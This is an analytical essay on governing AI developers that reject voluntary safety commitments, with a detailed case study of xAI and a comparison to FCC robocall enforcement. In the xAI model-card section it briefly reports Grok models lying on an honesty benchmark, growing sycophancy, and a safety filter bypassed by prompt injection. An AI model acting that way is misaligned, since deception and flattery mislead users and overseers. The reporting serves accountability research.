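# Governing AI developers that openly reject self-regulation norms

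## Voluntary AI safety norms and what it means to reject them

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. (xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in 2026 and has since been renamed SpaceXAI.) In 2023 governments began to take seriously the risk that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, or could escape human control. They had almost no law on the subject, so they asked the companies for voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires. The European Union and California have since adopted some binding rules, but much of the oversight of frontier AI still consists of promises that developers write, publish and enforce themselves.

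Voluntary safety norms apply only to the companies that take part in them. A developer openly rejects a norm when it publicly refuses to join one that most comparable firms accept, or when it joins and later publicly leaves. An authority's options then depend partly on what the other companies promised and how well they kept their promises.

### What developers have promised

Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023, when they accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to label AI-generated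 sound and images. For every significant new model, they would publish a report on its abilities, its limits and the results of its safety tests. The last two commitments, to study societal risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, are so broad that it is hard to see how a company could break them.

The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies joined in September 2023. Apple joined in July 2024.

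Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out the steps. Each company names the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, checks whether its models are close to them, and explains how it will keep the risk below them. If it cannot, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering these steps in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework explains how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether it has crossed them.

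By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. Nine contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. xAI's policy contains capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release, but no conditions for halting development.

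Testing by outsiders before release started slowly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their systems. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided access by late April 2024.

### How well the companies kept their word

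Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check on the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the commitments' own wording. They then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

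The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower one fits its company scores.) They did best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92.2%, but that average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US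 AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. A company may guard its weights well but not disclose how, for legitimate security reasons. A point doesn't necessarily show that the commitments had an effect, either. Every company reports its models' capabilities, for example, but would do so anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor performance or report it to the public. The study covers only signatories, so xAI, which never joined the White House commitments, has no score.

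The companies have put much more in writing since then, but it is not much easier to hold them to it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Much of the problem is that most companies use phrases like "may consider" even for decisions as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company broke its commitment.

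According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns on AI risk and is not a neutral source, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the old and new texts. Its expert panel gave no company a grade above C+, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

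Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them gain if all are careful, but a firm that cuts corners while the others hold back gains speed and market share. A pledge to pause only if rivals do too makes sense for a single company facing that problem, but it also means that one developer outside the norm can release the rest from it. A later refusal to pause would then probably not count as open rejection, because a firm cannot reject a norm that its peers no longer hold.

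The newest promises are in an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026. Its main terms are internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the six companies agreed to hire the auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.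 Still, specific tasks with deadlines are more than the 2023 text contained, and Wang and colleagues had asked for about this level of precision.

### Five kinds of conduct

People use "rejecting safety norms" to mean at least five different things. The simplest is refusing to sign an agreement. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the September 2026 meeting and left without signing. A missing signature alone is weak evidence of hostility, and both companies had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and in Seoul. Meta's public refusal in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models is a clearer case.

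A second way to reject a norm is to withdraw a commitment to it. After employee protests, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, and Wildeford reports that the company cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

Other companies sign voluntary commitments but do not follow through. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no safety framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, but also Western firms such as Mistral, which signed in May 2024 and is missing from the list of twelve companies with frameworks. These firms may attract less criticism than one that refuses outright, even though they have done no more to meet the commitment.

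A company can also sue over the rule, as xAI did at the end of 2025 over a California law on disclosing training data. Or it can pretend to obey, as Volkswagen did by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after the cars had been on sale for years. An AI developer that hid a dangerous test result from an auditor would also be pretending to obey.

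With the first four kinds, the authority knows roughly what it is dealing with. A firm with a legal or policy objection states it and gives reasons that others can examine and answer. The objection may be right. Wildeford, who ultimately favours stronger rules, points to American environmental reviews that have delayed clean-energy projects for years. Rules for a technology this young could easily go wrong in similar ways. If the firm sues, a court can also settle the dispute. An evader withholds the facts needed to argue the case at all. It can still make legal arguments and issue statements about principle, so these don't distinguish it from an objector. When a binding rule applies, the better test is whether the firm complies while it argues and accepts the ruling if it loses.

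A company that openly rejects a voluntary norm breaks no law by doing so, but it may still face legal consequences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States through negligence law, because courts ask what a reasonable firm would have done. The paper cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner negligent because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an inexpensive, well-known safety test could lose in court even if it had never promised to run one. However, someone would first have to suffer harm and prove what caused it.

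### Persuasion and the firms it does not reach

Regulators of factories, mines and nursing homes dealt with uncooperative firms long before AI. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that punishing every breach antagonizes firms that were willing to comply, while relying only on persuasion lets other firms take advantage. They proposed an enforcement pyramid. At its wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains and persuades. If the firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and at the narrow top suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

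The upper levels of the pyramid influence firms mostly without being used, because a manager who knows that the regulator can close the plant has a reason to take a polite phone call seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the bottom. The next level up is enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and a public agency approves them and punishes breaches.

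The White House and Seoul commitments had almost no enforcement measures behind them. An American official who caught a developer breaking its commitments in 2024 could perhaps have used consumer-protection law, which forbids companies to deceive their customers. That law can apply to a broken promise but not to a refusal to make one, so on this point a firm that signed ran more legal risk than a firm that did not.

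The pyramid also requires time for repeated rounds, in which the regulator acts, sees how the firm responds and acts again. This works only if the early rounds are survivable. Wildeford gives the example of Pennsylvania, which passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. If the worst fears about AI are right, the first failure might leave no chance for a second round. This is an argument for starting higher up the pyramid when the possible harm is very large, even with a firm that has done nothing wrong yet.

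The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite surveyed Australian nursing-home managers and later taxpayers, and her later work describes five postures that people take towards an authority. Committed people share the authority's aims, while those who capitulate go along with it to stay out of trouble. Resisters think the authority treats them unfairly and push back, but they still care how it treats them. Disengaged people no longer care. Game players look for ways to get what they want within the letter of the law. *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009) separates resistance from disengagement and game playing, which it calls dismissive. Fair hearings and respectful treatment can win back resisters, but they do little for people who do not recognise the authority's claim to judge them.

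Her evidence concerns individuals, and a large company may hold several postures at once, with a committed safety team and a dismissive owner. The distinction still explains a lot about voluntary norms, because a persuader can only offer or withdraw approval. A developer that wants government contracts, cautious business customers or recruits who care about safety has something to lose from a public rebuke. If a developer's owner, customers and political friends admire it for defying regulators, the same rebuke does it no harm and may even help it. Before trying to persuade such a firm, an authority has to find out whose good opinion the firm needs, which may be that of a bank or a supplier.

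### Self-regulation without sanctions: Responsible Care

The chemical industry adopted commitments similar to the AI ones a generation earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. By the end of the decade the American trade association had made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members pledged to follow principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with neighbours. In the programme's early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and the association relied on peer pressure.

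Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with chemical firms outside the programme, using the toxic emissions that American plants reported between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for plant size and type of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, and once the programme was running, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could defeat even a strong industry body if it had no explicit sanctions, because a poor performer could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little. Using different methods, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside.

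The parallel with AI is imperfect. Among the White House signatories, the earliest to join scored highest, averaging 69% against 44.6% for the second group, so there is no sign that the worst performers joined first. But nobody has compared signatories with similar companies that did not sign, and at present nobody could. King and Lenox could use emissions data because a 1986 federal law required every large plant to report it, whether or not the plant belonged to a voluntary program. Frontier AI developers file no equivalent record of dangerous test results or near misses.

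### When a penalty deters

If a firm does not want approval, the authority has to make rejection expensive. The basic condition is simple. Let *G* be what the firm gains by breaking a rule, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the authority catches the firm and makes the penalty stick. The rule deters a calculating firm only if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a firm stands to gain $100 million from breaking a commitment and faces a one-in-ten chance of punishment, only a penalty of more than $1 billion would deter it. A purely voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty, so the only deterrent is the loss of reputation.

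John Coffee, a law professor, showed in 1981 that the fine needed to deter a crime can be more than a company is able to pay. He imagined a company worth $10 million that could make $1 million by committing a crime. If the chance of getting caught is 8%, the fine has to exceed $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Threatening a larger fine doesn't help, because the company can't lose more than it has. Coffee called this the deterrence trap, and it arises whenever the chance of getting caught is smaller than the gain divided by the company's wealth. Judges make the problem worse, since they hesitate to impose even a fine the company can afford when employees, creditors and customers will bear much of it.

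The probability of a penalty, *p*, is usually small because violations are kept secret, but nobody needs to detect a refusal that the developer has announced. It remains uncertain whether any binding rule covers the conduct, whether the authority is willing to bring a case, and whether the penalty would survive appeals. The developer's gain, *G*, is a harder problem. A developer that believes a few months' lead could decide who controls the market may value *G* at a large share of the company's total worth, and then even a likely fine would be too small to deter it.

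Coffee proposed that, instead of paying a cash fine, a convicted company issue new shares to a public fund for crime victims. The penalty could then draw on the company's future profits as well as its existing cash, and the shareholders would bear the loss.

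## xAI's response to voluntary and legal demands

xAI has faced most of the milder tools an authority can use and several of the harsher ones. Since early 2025 it has had to deal with its own published deadline, new laws in California and Europe, a subpoena from a city council and rules on air pollution. Elon Musk, who founded the company in 2023 and controls it, has warned since 2014 that AI could threaten humanity. Disbelief in the risks therefore doesn't explain the company's record.

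### A missed deadline and a missing report

On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, xAI published a draft of the safety framework it had agreed to produce under the Seoul commitments, the *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (xAI, 2025), and promised an updated version "within three months". The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limit on Grok 3, which came out a week later. Its limits were mostly placeholders, such as a score of "X%" on a virology test, with 15% as an example value. xAI published the final version on 20 August, 102 days after the 10 May deadline.

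On 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that the Seoul text commits its signatories to disclose what their models can do and how they assessed the risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both worked for competitors. OpenAI and Google had also released models before the accompanying reports, though they eventually published them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

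xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model went on sale. It reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of practical virology on which expert virologists average 22%. The version on Grok's website scored 71%. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and described filters meant to block help with weapons.

The card also reports that Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request, and it attributes much of this to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse in late August. If so, the high refusal rate applies to a safer product than the one people were using in July.

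The card appeared five weeks after rival researchers complained, but EU law explains the timing at least as well as embarrassment does. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and xAI wrote that the card covered versions available to customers "including in the EU".

### Frameworks timed to the law

xAI's final *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), set two numerical conditions for release. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test with 1,000 questions. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, then separately asks what it believes, and counts a lie when the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

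The LessWrong critique calls these limits "near-meaningless", and later results support that view for the MASK limit. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version of its successor that reasons before answering lied in 49%, which was worse than Grok 4 but still passed by one percentage point. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion, rose from 7% to 19%. xAI lists sycophancy as a risk factor for losing control of a model but set no limit on it.

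The limit on restricted questions is stricter. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of dangerous biology questions, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the model's instructions. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so the 20% doesn't prove a breach. In the same card, xAI admitted that earlier refusal tests it had presented as multilingual had used only English prompts. It deserves credit for the correction, which no outsider could easily have made.

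xAI's next framework is marked 30 December 2025, in a file dated the 31st, the day before California's frontier AI law took effect. In this *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) declares that it complies with that law, which requires large developers to publish such a document and follow it. The two numerical limits remain. Much of the rest is softer than the February draft. If xAI learned of an imminent disaster, the draft had it "immediately notify" law enforcement. In the December version the company "may notify" the police if it decides that this is warranted. It also allows for releases where the expected benefits outweigh a risk that a test has identified.

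The December document ends with a disclosure about training data, which California required under a separate law that xAI was challenging in court at the time. By complying while it contested the law, xAI behaved as an objector, at least formally. However, the disclosure is thin. It gives the size of the data as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (the fragments of text that models read) and names no dataset. That month Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero both for disclosing its main public datasets and for naming the program it uses to collect web pages.

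The current framework took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained power to fine developers of general-purpose models. In it, xAI (2026) adopts the categories of the EU code's safety chapter and covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company promises to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The December version had no condition for halting development.

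But the June text drops the numerical limits. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving figures, and xAI itself decides what is acceptable. So the promise became broader and harder to check. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework may encourage the company to remove the numbers to avoid liability. xAI hasn't explained the change, and the EU code's wording may account for part of it.

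Safety reporting has improved since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, covers cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks, child safety and self-harm. Five days later, xAI corrected several of its results, including those for self-harm and MASK. The card's stated main purpose is to show where the model is most useful, and it has roughly twenty pages on capabilities, followed by about ten on dangerous abilities and safeguards.

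### The New York City subpoena

In mid-September 2026 Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked five developers to testify about AI safety. Only Meta agreed at first. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that Google and Anthropic declined by the 25 September deadline, and that Menin then authorised subpoenas for the four companies that had not accepted. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed over the weekend, Anthropic only hours before the council was due to serve the order. xAI had not answered, so Menin subpoenaed it on 28 September. Tissera (2026), in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, reports that this was the first time she had used the council's subpoena power.

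xAI ignored the subpoena too. Its four rivals testified on 5 October while its own seat stayed empty, and Menin announced that the council would go to court. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, gives Menin's account that the company agreed to appear after it heard that a judge might enforce the order. It testified on 16 October, 18 days after the subpoena.

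The subpoena worked faster than most legal tools, but the council learned little from it. It let xAI send either Musk or another representative, and the company chose Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager in government affairs. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that Menin used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds and asked about the safeguards. Castillo Madrid offered to have the safety team investigate that case. She also testified that she knew nothing about the dismissal of a former engineer who had raised safety concerns, although he testified at the same hearing. A subpoena that named the head of safety or demanded test records would probably have produced more information.

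The committee's chair, Carmen De La Rosa, was dissatisfied with the industry as a whole, saying AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" (The Riverdale Press, *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’*, 2026). Three of xAI's rivals had also appeared only after a threat, though they complied one step earlier than xAI did.

### Gas turbines without permits

xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, needed more electricity in 2024 than the local utility could supply quickly. The company brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in one place for less than a year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. The county health department granted a permit for 15 of them that July, about a year after the first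 ones arrived.

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters when the authorities do not. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, announced in June 2025 that it would sue xAI under this provision over the Memphis site, which is close to mostly Black neighbourhoods. It later sued over turbines that serve xAI's newer data centre, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Justice Department has supported xAI.

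The Act's maximum penalty in 2025 was about $124,000 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a full year would therefore cost at most about $45 million, though a court could count each turbine separately and impose far more. For a company spending billions of dollars on chips that are useless without power, a year's head start could easily be worth more than $45 million. The chance of paying anything also falls when the federal government takes the company's side. In the deterrence formula, *G* was large and *p* was small, even though the turbines were visible from the air.

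xAI has a legal argument for the exemption, and a court may accept it. Still, it built first and got permission for some of the turbines afterwards. With a frontier model that order would be much more dangerous, because nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous capability by granting a permit a year later.

### What former employees allege

Devin Kim, the engineer who testified in New York, is suing xAI in a California state court. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to give its leaders a presentation on safety. Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training.

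Other former employees have made similar statements anonymously. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays two interviews from The Verge. One person said they were disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content. The other claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. About half the company's founders had left by then. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution".

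No court has ruled on Kim's claims, and dismissed employees have reasons to describe a former employer harshly. His figure also predates the hearing by a year and covers only the people who trained models to behave safely, so it may leave out those who ran tests or built filters. xAI published filter results in the Grok 4.1 card, so "zero safety" can't be literally true, though a very small team could have published those results. xAI could settle much of the dispute by disclosing how many people work on safety and which of them can stop a release.

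### How far "open rejection" fits

xAI has formally accepted several commitments. It signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and in September 2026 it joined the accord with President Trump. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Musk backed him, as Axios reported. Musk gave up little by doing so, because a slowdown would also bind his rivals, but a developer that despised safety norms would not be expected to support one.

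xAI's record is only partly one of open rejection in the strict sense. The company did not join the White House commitments, and it declined the EU code's chapters on transparency and copyright, objecting publicly to the copyright terms. On safety frameworks, it has mostly signed and then delivered late or delivered little, which makes it closer to the Seoul signatories that published nothing than to Meta, which refused the whole EU code. Its silence towards the New York council is harder to classify, but it looks like disengagement in Valerie Braithwaite's scheme, because xAI offered no objection that anyone could answer.

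xAI missed its own deadline by more than three months, but published its next two frameworks just before legal dates in California and Europe. Other developers also revised their frameworks as those dates approached, so xAI may have been following the industry. Either way, the legal dates led xAI to publish when its own promise had not. The turbine case shows the limit of legal duties, because xAI disputed that the duty applied.

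### The 2026 AI Safety Index

Public grading is the mildest form of outside pressure. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The graders included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each company's overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero.

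| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
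| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

xAI fell from a D and fourth place in the previous edition to an F and seventh place. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked a breached threshold to a decision about release. Some of the fall may come from the method. The institute had added two indicators on current harms, one for major safety incidents and one for military use, and Grok's sexual images had caused an international scandal a few months earlier. xAI also left the questionnaire unanswered for the first time, so "no evidence" may partly mean that it didn't reply. Its June framework appeared after the cut-off and had no effect on the grade.

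The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it leaves out practices that companies rarely disclose, such as spending on the security of model weights. The grades also depend on the views of its experts, who choose how to weigh the evidence. Personal bias against Musk seems unlikely to explain the F, because he donated $10 million to the institute in 2015.

An F on the index doesn't show that a developer openly rejects self-regulation. Mistral scored below xAI even though it signed the whole EU code, and xAI did better than four other companies on safety frameworks. The index is useful for comparing what developers disclose, but it puts pressure on a company only if someone with power over that company acts on the grade.

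### Staff, customers, insurers and investors

Employees have sometimes been able to change an AI company's policy. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons followed staff protests. At xAI, the people who objected seem mostly to have left, and each departure makes the remaining staff less likely to object. A bill that Menin introduced in October 2026 would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law. This could reduce the financial risk of speaking up, but it wouldn't help employees who object to legal conduct.

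Customers have been forgiving. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised for its "horrific behavior". Within about a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts with three rivals. Business customers may be more cautious. xAI sells Grok 4.6 partly through other firms' products, including the coding tool Cursor and the data platforms Snowflake and Databricks, and any of these firms could demand independent test results before offering the model. There is no clear case yet of such pressure working.

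Insurers make factories install sprinklers by refusing to cover buildings without them, but several large insurers have moved towards leaving the AI market. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that companies including W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion makes customers bear more of the risk, which may lead them to question developers more closely, but gives the insurer no say over how a developer tests its models. A developer as rich as xAI's parent can also go without insurance.

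Investors had perhaps the best opportunity to press xAI on safety. In January 2026, with the scandal over Grok's images already under way, xAI raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than it had sought. It became part of SpaceX the next month, and since Musk controls SpaceX, outside shareholders can't easily force a change. The groups with the most money at stake have not visibly made safety a condition of dealing with xAI, though private pressure may still have an effect, because a concession made quietly to a large customer would leave no public trace.

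### Why competitors cannot simply act together

Other developers could exert more pressure if they acted together. For example, they could agree not to share security information with a company that refused outside testing, or to buy computing power only from suppliers that refused to serve that company. American antitrust law makes such plans risky. A single firm may generally choose whom it deals with, but the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

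Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers tried to stop copying by boycotting shops that sold copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, partly because it had set itself up as a private government with its own tribunals and fines. In the 1970s an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

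Competitors can still work together to write technical standards in an open process, share research on dangerous capabilities, and publish common tests, leaving each company to decide whether to adopt them. The legal risk grows when they agree to limit output, delay products or punish outsiders, which are the measures most likely to influence a developer that doesn't care about its reputation.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement, because under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling it is not enough to allege that competitors behaved alike. Several executives may have endorsed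 the same proposal in public without agreeing to anything among themselves. Even if the case fails, it could make company lawyers more cautious about safety talks. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that safety work need not wait for one.

The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials gives competitors no antitrust immunity. A binding order is much safer for the companies that obey it. If a regulator with legal authority orders suppliers to stop serving a firm, each can comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

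## Phone carriers that ignored robocall rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, can order carriers to stop serving another firm. It uses this power against small phone companies that pass on illegal robocalls, which are automated calls that play a recorded or synthetic voice, often to sell worthless insurance or impersonate a bank. Such a company may be a few people with rented servers. It takes in calls over the internet, many from abroad, and passes them for a small fee to a larger carrier that can deliver them. Unlike a developer that refuses a voluntary commitment, these companies broke binding rules. But many did not answer the regulator's letters, much as xAI at first did not answer the New York council.

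### Fines that went unpaid

The FCC at first relied on fines. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal found, through a freedom-of-information request, that the FCC had ordered violators of robocall and telemarketing rules to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and that the government had collected $6,790 of it (Fox News, *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790*).

The count was slightly unfair because two fines from 2018, of $120 million and $82 million, made up nearly all of the total and were less than a year old. The Federal Trade Commission, which also pursues illegal telemarketers, had done better but had still collected only $121 million of the $1.5 billion in court judgments it had won since 2004, according to IAPP's *FCC and FTC admit challenges to collecting penalties*.

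An FCC spokesman gave two reasons why fines go uncollected (Harton, 2019). The agency cannot enforce its own fines and has to pass unpaid ones to the Justice Department, and many of the targets are individuals or small operations. These targets are in Coffee's deterrence trap, and government lawyers have little reason to spend months on a case that will bring in almost nothing. The FCC kept issuing larger fines, but they did not solve this problem. In March 2021 it imposed a record $225 million fine for health-insurance robocalls that displayed false numbers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Imposes Record $225 Million Fine for Spoofed Health Insurance Robocalls*, 2021).

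### From caller authentication to a list of carriers

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in 2019, gave the FCC other tools, the first of which deals with fake caller numbers. Since June 2021, most large carriers have had to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The signature shows which carrier vouched for the call, but a carrier can vouch for a fraudulent call, and the system does not work on older, non-internet lines.

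Tracing fills some of these gaps. The Industry Traceback Group, which a telecom trade association runs, starts with a suspicious call and asks the recipient's carrier which company passed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the origin of the call or a company that does not answer. Carriers have 24 hours to reply. A carrier that does not reply can hide the caller, but the trace still identifies that carrier.

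The FCC then needed a way to punish providers that did not respond, and it used the Robocall Mitigation Database, which it had opened in April 2021. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how the database works. Every phone provider has to file its business details, the state of its caller authentication and a plan for preventing illegal calls. There are now more than 11,000 filings. Except for emergency calls, other carriers may accept calls directly from a provider only if it is listed. Once the FCC removes a provider, other carriers have two business days to stop taking its calls, and the provider may not file again until two FCC bureaus consent.

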